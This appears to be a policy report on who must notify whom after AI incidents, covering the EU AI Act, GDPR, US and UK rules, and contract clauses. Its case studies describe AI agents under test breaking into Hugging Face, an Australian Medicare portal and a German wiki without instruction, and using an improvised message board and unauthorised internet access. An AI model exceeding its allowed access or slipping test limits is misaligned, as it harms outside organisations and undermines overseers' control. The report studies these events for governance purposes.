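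Suppose an employer in Lyon buys a recruitment system from a Dutch software company and discovers in January 2028 that the system has been rejecting every applicant over 50. This may breach EU rules against age discrimination. Under Article 26(5), the employer must immediately tell the software company first, then any importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act in that country. If the employer can't reach the software company, it must instead follow the rules for the software company's report.

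Article 73 also requires the software company to report to the authority. Jones Walker (2025), a US law firm, puts the deadline at two to 15 days, depending on the incident. The limit is normally 15 days, but ten for a death and two for the most disruptive incidents. The 15 days can start when the deployer, here the employer, becomes aware of the incident, so if the employer waits 12 days before telling the software company, the company may have only three left.

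The deployer also reports directly to the authority, so a software company that wants to hide the problem can't block the report. It still makes sense for the deployer to tell the software company first, because the company may be able to fix the system for every other customer the same day.

But if the software company built its system on another developer's model, neither Article 26(5) nor Article 73 requires anyone to tell that developer. A fault in the model could cause the same discrimination in dozens of other products before the developer heard about it. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, but they can report only the incidents they know about.

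Under Article 25, a downstream company also becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies one that remains high-risk. If the employer in Lyon retrained the recruitment system enough to count as a substantial modification, it would have to make the provider's report itself.

### The postponement to 2027 and 2028

The employer's duty is not yet in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the postponed rules apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems such as recruitment software, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products. A company with an older system should also check the AI Act's transitional rules, which the Omnibus clarified.

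The date for Article 73 is less clear. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* says the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Articles 25 and 26 are in Section 3, but Article 73 is in a different chapter. *Article 73*, an online copy of the provision from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, gives a starting date of 2 August 2026.

Even on that basis, Article 73 probably covers no systems until Section 1 applies, because Section 1 contains the classification that makes a system "high-risk". The Omnibus postponed that section, so providers' duty to report probably did not begin in August 2026. A provider that learns of a death or serious discrimination before Section 1 applies could report voluntarily rather than rely on this argument.

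The Commission's guidance may settle some of the details. The September 2025 draft sets out each company's duties and explains how Article 73 interacts with other EU reporting rules, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025). The Commission had planned for the final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus then changed the timetable.

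### Supplier agreements under Article 25(4)

Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with companies that supply AI systems, tools, services, components or processes for that system. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The postponement of Article 26 also applies to Article 25(4).

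For the recruitment system, the model developer might have to explain the model's known weaknesses and help find out why it rejected older applicants. The software company could then explain the problem in its report to the authority, which it might not be able to do without the developer's help.

Article 25(4) of the Act requires the supplier to give information to the system's provider. It does not require the software company to tell the model developer about an incident, even a theft of the weights, but the two companies can add that duty to the same agreement.

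Article 25(4) also exempts suppliers that make tools or components, other than general-purpose AI models, available to the public under a free and open-source licence.

### The two-step duty for personal data

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, a report can pass from a host to its customer and then to an authority. Walden and Michels (2022) examine how the GDPR's notification duties apply to cloud providers. The law distinguishes the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from the processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. When a developer stores its users' chat logs with a cloud provider, the developer is usually the controller and the provider the processor.

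Under Article 33, a processor that becomes aware of a personal data breach must tell the controller without undue delay. The controller must then tell the data-protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk.

This arrangement suits a host that can't tell what its customers' files contain, because the host doesn't have to judge how dangerous the breach is. The exception for low-risk breaches applies only to the controller's report. Each company also knows whom it has to tell.

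Its main weakness is that the host has no deadline in hours. If the host takes five days to tell the developer and the developer uses its full 72 hours, the authority hears about the breach after eight days.

Article 33 applies only to personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person, so it doesn't normally cover model weights. Weights might count as personal data if someone could extract people's names or medical details from the model, but the reporting duty would then exist to protect those people, not because the model was dangerous.

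Suppose the intruder in Frankfurt copies the weights and a list of 40 volunteers who tested the model. The GDPR requires the host to tell the developer about the list, because it contains personal data, but not about the weights, which may have cost hundreds of millions of euros to train. An honest host would surely mention both, but one that reported only what the GDPR requires could leave the weights out. Extending Article 33's two steps to weights, preferably with a fixed deadline for the host, would require it to report their theft too.

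### The US rule that is almost finished

The 2022 Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) will create the broadest US reporting duty for hosts. The duty takes effect only once the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) publishes a final rule. CISA missed the legal deadline in October 2025 and two later targets before it sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. The review was still under way on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). Until the rule takes effect, private companies' reports to CISA are generally voluntary.

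The US CIRCIA rule on reporting cyber incidents is expected to take effect in early 2027, according to the National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). It would cover companies in 16 sectors, including information technology, mostly those above a size limit. One security executive estimates that it would apply to 316,000 organisations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (2026). A company would have to report a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one had occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours.

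Under CISA's 2024 proposal for CIRCIA, a substantial loss of confidentiality would be enough to make an incident reportable, so the theft of a customer's weights could qualify even if the service never stopped. But a host with thousands of customers could argue that losing one customer's files isn't substantial for the host. CISA may also have changed the definitions since the proposal. None of these accounts mentions a duty to tell the customer, so under CIRCIA, as under NIS2, the authority could learn of the theft before the developer does.

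### The SEC rule on material incidents

Companies listed on US stock exchanges already have to disclose cyber incidents that are material, which broadly means important to investors. They must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, within four business days of determining that an incident is material. Defence contractors have a separate duty to report within 72 hours.

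The SEC rule is of limited use to a developer whose host loses its weights. The loss of one customer's files may not be material to a cloud company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue. If the host does file, its public disclosure doesn't have to name the customer. A listed developer may itself have to disclose a theft from rented machines, because the rule covers systems a company uses as well as those it owns. Unlisted companies generally have no duty under the rule.

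The SEC may change the rule. In January 2026 its chairman, Paul Atkins, asked for comments on cybersecurity disclosures. In April the American Bankers Association and four other associations asked the SEC to withdraw Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the specific requirement for incidents, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations offer recommendations for revising SEC cybersecurity disclosures* (2026). They prefer the older approach of disclosing material incidents under general principles. In September, Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* still listed the SEC duty as in effect.

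### The UK bill

Britain's Network and Information Systems Regulations of 2018 already cover cloud providers. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend them to most commercial data centres and strengthen the reporting duties. Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* placed it at Report Stage in the House of Lords, one of the last steps before a bill becomes law. The government tabled a further amendment on 19 October 2026 to help it understand how AI cyber incidents occur, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Later regulations would have to set the details.

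The bill would cover data centres with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if a company runs the site only for itself, according to Mondaq's *Data And Cyber School*. About 100 eight-chip servers drawing 10 kilowatts each would reach the 1-megawatt threshold, so the bill would cover even a fairly small AI data centre.

Under the bill, a host would have to notify its regulator of an incident within 24 hours and send a full report within 72. Felix explains in *Building a resilient nation* that the host would also have to tell its customers about significant incidents. This duty could be the bill's most useful addition for developers if it covers harm to the customer as well as disruption of the service. The maximum fine would be £17 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover.

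### Who must tell whom

| Event | Who must tell the developer | Who must tell an authority | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone copies one customer's weights from an EU host, and services keep running | Nobody clearly; the host must suggest protective steps if a significant threat remains | Probably the host, within 24 hours, 72 hours and one month | Yes |
| An attack is likely to disrupt an EU host's services | The host, where appropriate, if the incident is significant | The host, if the incident is significant, in the same three stages | Yes |
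| Burglars take servers from an EU data centre | Nobody, unless the service is likely to suffer | The data centre, in the same three stages | Yes |
| Someone copies personal data that an EU host stores for the developer | The host, without undue delay | The developer, within 72 hours, unless the risk to people is unlikely | Yes |
| A high-risk AI system causes a serious incident in the EU | The deployer must tell the system's provider, but nobody has to tell the developer of an underlying model | The deployer and the provider | Deployer: from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028; provider: probably the same |
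| Someone copies licensed weights from a customer outside NIS2 | Nobody | Nobody | No duty |
| A substantial cyber incident hits a US host that CIRCIA covers | Nobody | The host, within 72 hours | Not as of 11 November 2026 |
| A material cyber incident hits a listed US company | Nobody directly, though the filing is public | The listed company, within four business days of finding it material | Yes |
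| A significant incident hits a data centre that the UK bill covers | The host, as part of its duty to customers | The host, within 24 and 72 hours | Not as of October 2026 |
| A tenant uses rented computing power to attack others, without compromising the host | Nobody | Nobody as host | No duty |

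## Who told whom in the misuse incidents of 2026

In the best-documented misuse incidents of 2026, AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) broke into other organisations' systems during training or testing. Their developers hadn't asked them to. Nobody stole chips or model weights in these incidents. Neither the developer nor the victim could see the whole event, because the developer had records of what its agents did and the victim had records of its own systems.

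A victim can hear about a break-in late because nobody noticed it sooner (slow detection) or because someone noticed it but didn't tell the victim promptly (slow notice). A notification duty can fix only slow notice, because a company can't report what it hasn't discovered. To separate the two delays, an investigator needs four dates: when the event happened, when any party first knew, when the victim heard, and when an authority or the public heard.

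### Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a US company, hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems, according to OpenAI's technical report. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, Hugging Face wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". It was still working out whether the attack had affected customers' data. It knew that an AI agent was responsible but not which model powered it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

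At first, OpenAI didn't know about its role in the attack either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an internal alert led OpenAI to discover unexpected behaviour by its agents, but staff saw no connection with Hugging Face. The next day they found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while dealing with the attack. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI learned of its role. OpenAI disclosed its role to Hugging Face the same day and to the public on 21 July.

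OpenAI's notice came nine days after the attack began, but on the same day it made the connection. Slow detection therefore caused nearly all of the delay, and OpenAI would have met even a deadline of 24 hours from discovery. It probably had no legal deadline in the United States. Fortune (2026) reported that no US legislation required OpenAI to disclose such incidents, although the EU's AI Act might. As a Hugging Face customer, OpenAI could have had a contractual duty to report misuse, but that duty could not have led to an earlier notice unless OpenAI had known more.

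Requiring the victim to report might have saved more time. Hugging Face's investigation turned up the name of an OpenAI server and an outside account that OpenAI's staff also found. If Hugging Face had this information by 17 July and recognised it, it could have told OpenAI when OpenAI got in touch, three days before the two companies worked it out. OpenAI's agents were still running during those three days, and on 19 July they gained further access to OpenAI's own systems.

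But if a rule required victims to contact the operator of every machine in their logs, many notices would go to companies that had done nothing wrong, because attackers often work through other people's machines. If the operator was the attacker, the notice would give it a chance to delete the evidence. Victims could instead give the details to an authority, which could compare them with reports from developers. In July, however, OpenAI had nothing to report until the 19th, so this would have helped only if the authority had approached OpenAI first.

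### Warning signs before the attack

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several warning signs. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, responders traced another alert to a cybersecurity test, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of an internal server. OpenAI took the server offline that day, and on 6 July it told JFrog, which makes the server's software, about the flaw the agents had used. Testing resumed on 7 July.

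OpenAI told its software supplier about the flaw within a day or so, but it had no reason to tell Hugging Face, because the attack was still several days away. Agents had already used some Hugging Face users' logins in May, but OpenAI found no evidence connecting the activity of 26 May with the July attack.

A broader duty could have applied before there was a victim. If developers had to tell an authority whenever agents escaped the limits of a test, OpenAI would have had something to report by 5 July at the latest, six days before the attack began. Staff at laboratories that hold dangerous germs have a similar duty to report signs of unauthorised access as well as missing material. An authority might not have acted within six days, but preparing the report might still have helped, because someone at OpenAI would have had to explain what the agents were doing. OpenAI wrote that the significance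 of the agents' messages was not apparent at the time to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. It also accepted, with hindsight, that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

Most of these dates come from OpenAI. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their review therefore can't confirm when OpenAI first suspected its own agents or how quickly it told Hugging Face. Hugging Face's announcement of 16 July does independently confirm that Hugging Face knew about the intrusion before OpenAI knew of its own part in it.

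OpenAI has also revised its public account. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, on his personal blog, Dubach notes that OpenAI later reported limited use of four accounts on outside services. He argues that such corrections are a problem only if a company makes them silently. Anyone judging whether a company met a deadline should keep the dated versions, because a later account can include facts the company didn't know at the time.

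### The Australian Medicare portal

An agency called Services Australia runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament show when each office learned that an OpenAI agent had broken into Medicare's statistics portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges these messages into a timeline.

The agent, which OpenAI had asked to research medical spending, got into the portal early on 19 June Australian time (18 June in the United States). OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. The team was reviewing past training and test runs after the Hugging Face attack, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. OpenAI emailed Services Australia at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September.

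Press reports disagree on the dates. WBOI's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) gives the date of access as 18 July, a month later than the other accounts, which appears to be a mistake. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts 84 days from access to notice, but it uses the American date for the access and the Australian date for the notice. With Australian dates for both, the gap is 83 days.

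Of those 83 days, 54 passed before OpenAI recorded the incident on 12 August and 29 passed after. OpenAI may have discovered the incident shortly before recording it, so detection took at most 54 days and notice took at least 29. A 72-hour deadline starting on 12 August would have required OpenAI to email Services Australia by 15 August, 26 days sooner, but no deadline of this kind could have shortened the first 54 days.

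OpenAI told ITPro that it had spent the time between discovery and notice "validating and investigating the facts" (*Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, gave a similar reason to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October, but accepted that OpenAI should have told the affected organisations much sooner. He said that "it is better to inform even with partial information" (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, 2026).

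The explanation is plausible, because OpenAI was searching through billions of runs and some of what it found must have been harmless. A government agency that received every unchecked suspicion would soon stop reading them. But checking with the victim is often the quickest way to find out what happened. Services Australia had its own server records, so a short message in August could have let both organisations investigate at once. Hugging Face had announced its own break-in within days, before it knew who was responsible or how much data the attacker had reached.

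However, the two companies had different incentives, because Hugging Face was reporting as a victim and OpenAI was reporting what its own agent had done. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, WBOI reported. A company facing that possibility has a reason to involve its lawyers before it writes to the victim, although OpenAI has not mentioned this in its public explanations.

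### What happened after the email arrived

OpenAI sent the email to a public address for reporting security flaws. Staff check that inbox once a day, and it attracts hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware. They saw the email at 2.12 p.m. on 11 September, nearly 36 hours after it arrived. They started testing the claim after the weekend and confirmed the flaw on 15 September, when the agency reported it to the Australian Cyber Security Centre. The prime minister's office heard nine days after OpenAI's email. Officials weren't confident they knew what the agent had been doing until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on 22 September. Albanese announced the break-in on 24 September, Australian time.

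The email's wording may have contributed to the delay. It disclosed that an OpenAI model had found and used a way into the server, but called this a "security vulnerability". OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) had already introduced a policy on telling other companies about flaws in their software. That policy suited the notice to JFrog, which needed to fix a product. Services Australia also needed to find out what an intruder had done on its server, and a public inbox for flaw reports was a poor place to send news of an intrusion.

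Only OpenAI knew about the break-in, so moving the duty to another company wouldn't have helped. Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered it without the email. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Australia would also investigate why its own systems had missed it. It would be better to give the developer a deadline and name a second recipient for its report. If OpenAI had also been required to notify the Australian Cyber Security Centre directly, the centre would have learned of the break-in five days sooner.

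In October, Australia was still considering whether to require companies to report AI-related cybersecurity incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic, another US developer, told the inquiry that they would welcome such a rule. California's reporting law would probably not have helped, because the break-in injured nobody. The agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. If patients' records had been stolen, the same month of silence would have left patients with a month less to protect themselves.

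On 16 September, after its email but before Albanese's announcement, OpenAI published a framework for reporting what it calls misalignment, in which a model takes actions its developer didn't intend. OpenAI published six incident reports with the framework, but apparently none covered the Medicare break-in. Under the framework, cases that affect another organisation go on a "Slow Track", although OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice as soon as possible.

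Delaying a public announcement can protect the victim. Services Australia had confirmed the flaw only the day before the framework appeared, and government staff worried that OpenAI would go public before they were ready. This does not justify delaying the private message to the victim, so a notification duty should set separate deadlines for the private message and the public announcement. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI would now notify affected organisations immediately.

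### The German wiki

In a separate incident, OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* explains that OpenAI treated the Hugging Face attack as a security incident and followed the usual procedure, but treated the wiki takeover as an example of misalignment like others it had already shared. Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about the takeover for weeks and kept it hidden while they dealt with the Hugging Face attack. A spokesperson denied that the legal team had discouraged an investigation.

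If that report is correct, the delay was in notification, at least to the public, and OpenAI's choice of label may have caused much of it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on reporting "critical safety incidents" to outsiders, but an event that staff classify as a research finding may never reach that procedure. A duty triggered by "unauthorised access to another organisation's system" would avoid this problem because it would apply whichever team handled the event.

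The wiki case is also the only one of these incidents in which an EU authority has confirmed receiving a report. The European Commission told journalists on 7 September that it had an incident report from OpenAI but wouldn't say when the report had arrived. Fortune puts the AI Act's deadline at 15 days for serious incidents, or two for the most severe. Without knowing when OpenAI first learned of the incident and when it reported it, outsiders can't judge whether it met either deadline. OpenAI said AI companies have no clear standard for reporting misalignment, but The Next Web points out that the company has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

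After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of similar cases. One of them, Representative Pat Ryan, said the company had refused to answer their questions.

### Anthropic's tests and the contractor Irregular

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). If the first break-in happened in April, the public learned of it at least 91 days later. It is unclear from this whether Anthropic was slow to detect the break-ins or to disclose them, and it may have told the three organisations privately before the public announcement. In October, Anthropic's head of safeguards told the Australian inquiry that the company had looked for similar cases involving Australian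 government systems and found none.

Other incidents involved Britain's AI Security Institute and Irregular, a contractor that tests AI models. According to Dubach, OpenAI described these as separate from the Hugging Face attack.

An outside tester makes it harder to assign the duty to report, because a third organisation has part of the evidence. Suppose a contractor tests a developer's model on its own machines, and the agent breaks into a software company by mistake. The contractor can see which outside systems the agent reached, but the developer may not. As with a host, a deadline that binds only the developer may not start until the contractor tells the developer about the break-in.

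In that case the contractor should tell the software company directly, as well as the developer. The developer may then need to warn others, because it can check whether the same model has done the same thing in tests elsewhere.

### The dates compared

The table uses Australian time for the Medicare case. A blank cell means that the accounts described above don't give the date.

| Case | Event | First knowledge by any party | Notice to the victim | Notice to an authority or the public |
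|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July | 20 July, when OpenAI told it whose agents were probably responsible | Public: 16 July (from Hugging Face) and 21 July (from OpenAI) |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | 10 September | Australian Cyber Security Centre: 15 September; public: 24 September |
| German wiki | | OpenAI, some weeks before early September | | European Commission: by 7 September |
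| Anthropic's tests | From April | | | Public: 30 July |

Only the Hugging Face and Medicare cases have enough dates to separate the two delays. Slow detection caused nearly all of the delay in the Hugging Face case and probably more than half in the Medicare case. Two cases are too few to show that this is typical. By October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, and most of those notices have no public timeline. The Hugging Face attack became public because the victim announced it, and the Medicare break-in because a prime minister did. OpenAI may have told the other organisations faster or more slowly.

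The companies also decide how thoroughly to search for incidents. OpenAI said its search for past incidents, which goes back to November 2025, was using about 7,000 dedicated chips and costing more than $500,000 a day. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in through that search. A notification duty alone could discourage such searches, because a company that searches more thoroughly finds more incidents it has to report. Regulators could reduce that risk by also requiring developers to keep records of their agents' activity and review them regularly. If OpenAI had reviewed its June runs within a week and told Services Australia within three days of finding the break-in, the agency would have known by the end of June.

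## Writing notification duties into contracts

Hardly any law requires a host to tell a developer about stolen model weights, or a reseller to tell an exporter about missing servers. A developer or exporter that wants such notice usually has to require it by contract. It must decide which events require notice, how sure a company must be before giving it, who receives it, when it is due and what it contains. It must also settle who tells the authority, what evidence to keep and how the duty reaches subcontractors.

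The US Defense Department's procurement rules, known as DFARS, include a standard clause that covers all of these points, *252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024). The clause protects sensitive but unclassified defence information, which could include the weights of a model trained for the department. According to ND-ISAC's *DFARS Clause 252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting*, it is required in every contract except those solely for commercial off-the-shelf items, so a contract for standard servers might not contain it.

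CoreWeave, a US company that rents out AI chips, has filed two of its large contracts with the SEC, both from 2025. They are its *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, signed in May, and its *Master Services Agreement* with Meta. CoreWeave blacked out parts of both, including the time limits for its own notices, so outsiders can't judge whether it meets them.

| | DFARS 252.204-7012 | CoreWeave and OpenAI | CoreWeave and Meta |
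|---|---|---|---|
| Event | A cyber incident that affects a contractor's system, the defence information on it, or critical support | Loss of, or unauthorised access to, confidential information; unauthorised access to certain subcontractors' facilities | Unauthorised or accidental loss, use or disclosure of confidential information, or access to it; certain failures of safeguards |
| Deadline | 72 hours from discovery | "Without undue delay" for CoreWeave; at most 72 hours for OpenAI | "Immediately" for CoreWeave; "promptly" for Meta |
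| Telling an authority | The company that discovers the incident reports directly | CoreWeave may disclose confidential details only with OpenAI's consent or under legal compulsion | CoreWeave needs Meta's written approval unless the law requires a report |
| Subcontractors | Must accept the same clause | CoreWeave is liable for what they do | Must accept CoreWeave's applicable obligations |

### Listing the events

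For weights, the list of events that require notice should include unauthorised copying, attempts at it, and stolen logins that could open the files. For chips, it should include a missing server, a refused inspection, and any change in a server's address or user. For rented computing power, it should include use of the machines to break into someone else's systems.

Companies often borrow a definition from privacy law instead, and that definition may not cover model weights. CoreWeave's public *Data Processing Agreement* defines "Processed Customer Data" as personal data, and a security incident as a compromise of that data or its safeguards. Theft of model weights alone might not count as an incident unless the same safeguards also protected personal data. In the OpenAI contract, "Processed Customer Data" covers any file stored in the customer's environment.

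Even the OpenAI contract leaves some doubt about whether it covers model weights. Its definition of an incident refers to confidential information that one party disclosed to the other, or that the other obtained by inspection or observation. CoreWeave could argue that OpenAI never "disclosed" files that CoreWeave isn't allowed to open. Meta avoided this argument by stating that everything it stores is confidential information. A drafter can avoid it more simply by naming model weights in the list.

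The OpenAI definition also excludes losses that "such Party" caused by breaching the contract, but doesn't make clear which party that is. On one reading, CoreWeave wouldn't have to report a theft that began with an OpenAI employee's carelessness. A host can't know on the first day whose fault a theft was, so contracts should deal with fault in the liability clause, not in the list of reportable events.

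The defence clause covers only incidents that happen through computer networks. If thieves take a server from a lorry, the clause does not require the contractor to report the theft, even if the server holds defence information.

In a clause on diverted chips, a sanctions definition is a poor substitute for a list of events that must be reported. Cerebras' *Master Services Agreement* (2023), a contract between the US chip maker and the Emirati technology group G42, defines a "Sanctioned Person" using official sanctions lists and names embargoed places such as Iran and North Korea, but not China. A supplier that reused this definition in a diversion clause could miss a Chinese company that is on no sanctions list but can't lawfully buy the chips.

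Hardware transfers within a corporate group can also go unnoticed. Under a separate framework agreement, G42 or any of its affiliates could order hardware from Cerebras. If one affiliate later passed the hardware to another, they might not think of this as a change of end user. The contract should list each server's serial number, its address and the exact legal name of its user, and require a notice if any of these changes.

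A duty to report misuse of rented machines is harder to write into a contract, because the host usually has little right to look at what its customers are doing. OpenAI promised CoreWeave that it would try to suspend any user who broke the rules, but not that it would tell CoreWeave. CoreWeave also gave up the right to end the contract over unlawful use, and can only ask OpenAI to cover the resulting claims. Amazon Web Services (AWS), a much larger cloud provider, may suspend a customer whose use endangers "any third party", according to a copy of its terms on ConductAtlas. AWS notifies the customer of the suspension, but the clause doesn't require it to warn the third party.

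### Suspicion or confirmation

A contract can require a company to give notice when it suspects an event, when it reasonably believes one has happened, or when it has confirmed one. Later triggers produce fewer false alarms, but a company that has to report only confirmed events can delay notice by investigating slowly.

The defence clause requires a report upon "discovery", and it defines a compromise to include cases where unauthorised copying "may have occurred", so a contractor can't wait until it is sure. The CoreWeave contracts have no such wording, so a host that sees a large transfer at night could argue that it has discovered a transfer but not yet a security incident.

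The contract does require OpenAI to warn CoreWeave when OpenAI knows that it is "reasonably likely" to be unable to pay its fees at some point in the next four months. The same "reasonably likely" standard would work for a theft of model weights.

A measurable trigger leaves less room for dispute over when notice is due. If a model's weights take up 1 terabyte, the contract could require the host to give notice whenever more than 500 gigabytes leave the storage folder in a week for an address the developer hasn't approved. A weekly limit would catch a thief who sends 100 files of 10 gigabytes each in a week, but not one who takes 50 gigabytes a week for 20 weeks, so the contract should keep reasonable suspicion as a second trigger. For chips, the contract could require notice when a server fails to answer a location check for three days, so that no one has to decide first whether it has been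 stolen.

Two terms in the OpenAI contract reduce the burden of giving notice early. A notice from CoreWeave doesn't count as an admission of fault, and CoreWeave repays OpenAI's costs of helping with an investigation unless OpenAI's own security failure caused the incident. Without such terms, a company's lawyers have good reason to hold back a notice until they know who is to blame.

### Naming the recipient

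Under its contract with OpenAI, CoreWeave sends incident notices to the account holder's email address, with a copy to a recipient whose name CoreWeave blacked out. An account address may belong to whoever set up the account or pays the bills. If nobody checks it at weekends, an email sent at 11 p.m. on Friday can go unread for 58 hours, until 9 a.m. on Monday. OpenAI's notice to Services Australia went unread for nearly 36 hours in an inbox that staff checked once a day.

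Core42, an Emirati cloud company, asks customers in its *Services Agreement* for a security contact who can "be available immediately when needed", but says only that it "may" use the contact to warn them. Core42 therefore doesn't commit to warning customers, even if they keep someone on call all night.

The contract should give a telephone number that someone answers at any hour, and a deputy's number. The recipient should have to acknowledge the notice within an hour, and if it doesn't, the sender should call the deputy. A test call twice a year would show whether the numbers still work.

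An exporter should direct notices about missing servers to its compliance staff as well as its sales staff, because the sales staff may not want to lose the customer. Sending each notice to both departments also makes it harder for one dishonest employee to hide it. Prosecutors allege that insiders took part in the Supermicro scheme.

### Adding up the deadlines

At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, a subcontractor that maintains a host's storage discovers that someone has copied a developer's weights. The subcontractor has 72 hours to tell the host, the host then has 72 hours to tell the developer, and the developer then has 72 hours to tell an authority. If each company uses all its time, the authority hears nine days after the discovery, on Wednesday 10 March, even though every company has met its deadline.

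Cutting the first two deadlines to 24 hours each reduces the total to 24 + 24 + 72 = 120 hours, or five days. Sending notices to several recipients at once saves more time.

| Arrangement | Host hears by | Developer hears by | Authority hears by |
|---|---|---|---|
| In sequence: 72, 72 and 72 hours | Thursday 4 March | Sunday 7 March | Wednesday 10 March |
| In sequence: 24, 24 and 72 hours | Tuesday 2 March | Wednesday 3 March | Saturday 6 March |
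| Subcontractor tells host and developer within 24 hours; developer has 72 | Tuesday 2 March | Tuesday 2 March | Friday 5 March |
| Subcontractor tells all three within 72 hours | Thursday 4 March | Thursday 4 March | Thursday 4 March |
| Subcontractor tells all three within 24 hours | Tuesday 2 March | Tuesday 2 March | Tuesday 2 March |

A statutory deadline that starts when the developer learns of a theft doesn't correct this, because it controls only the last step. In the slowest arrangement, the developer learns of the theft on Sunday 7 March. If the law gave it 24 hours instead of 72, the authority would hear on Monday 8 March, still a week after the discovery. Even if the developer had to report immediately, six days would already have passed. Only the contracts, or a law that puts a duty directly on the host and the subcontractor, can shorten those six days.

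Some contracts set no fixed deadline for notification. Law Insider's *Common use of Security Incident Clause in Contracts*, from an online library of contract clauses, quotes an AWS promise to notify customers "without undue delay after becoming aware" of an incident, the same open-ended standard that GDPR Article 33 sets for hosts. The promise comes from a data processing addendum that AWS makes part of its service terms. A customer could reasonably expect notice within a day or two, but would have to prove that a longer delay was "undue".

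Rules on when a notice counts as received can add more time. The OpenAI contract treats an email as received 24 hours after it is sent. If the contracts in the example used that rule and each company started counting only then, two emails would add as much as 48 hours, and the authority might not hear of the event for 11 days. It is better to count from when the recipient learns of the event or when the sender sends the notice, whichever is earlier.

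### What the notice must contain

The Meta contract has the more useful list of what a notice must include. CoreWeave must describe the incident, which of Meta's resources it affected, what CoreWeave has done and plans to do, what it recommends, and whom to contact. CoreWeave can't delay the notice because details are missing; it must send what it has and add the rest later.

For a theft of weights, the developer also needs to know when the host first saw the transfer, which account made it, how much data left and where it went. The developer can help the host recognise a theft by telling it in advance which folders matter most, without describing the model. For missing servers, the notice should give the serial numbers, the last confirmed location and who last had access.

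Every notice should also state which authorities the sender has told. Otherwise each company may assume that another has already made the report.

The host may have promised confidentiality to other customers affected by the same intruder. According to Law Insider's *AWS Assistance Sample Clauses*, AWS gives the information it "is able to disclose", taking account of restrictions on disclosure. A contract can limit what the host can leave out by naming a few facts the host must always give, such as the time, the account and the amount of data.

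### Who tells the authority

The simplest choice is to make one company, usually the developer, responsible for reporting. But if the developer keeps a theft quiet, the host's confidentiality clause can prevent anyone else from reporting it.

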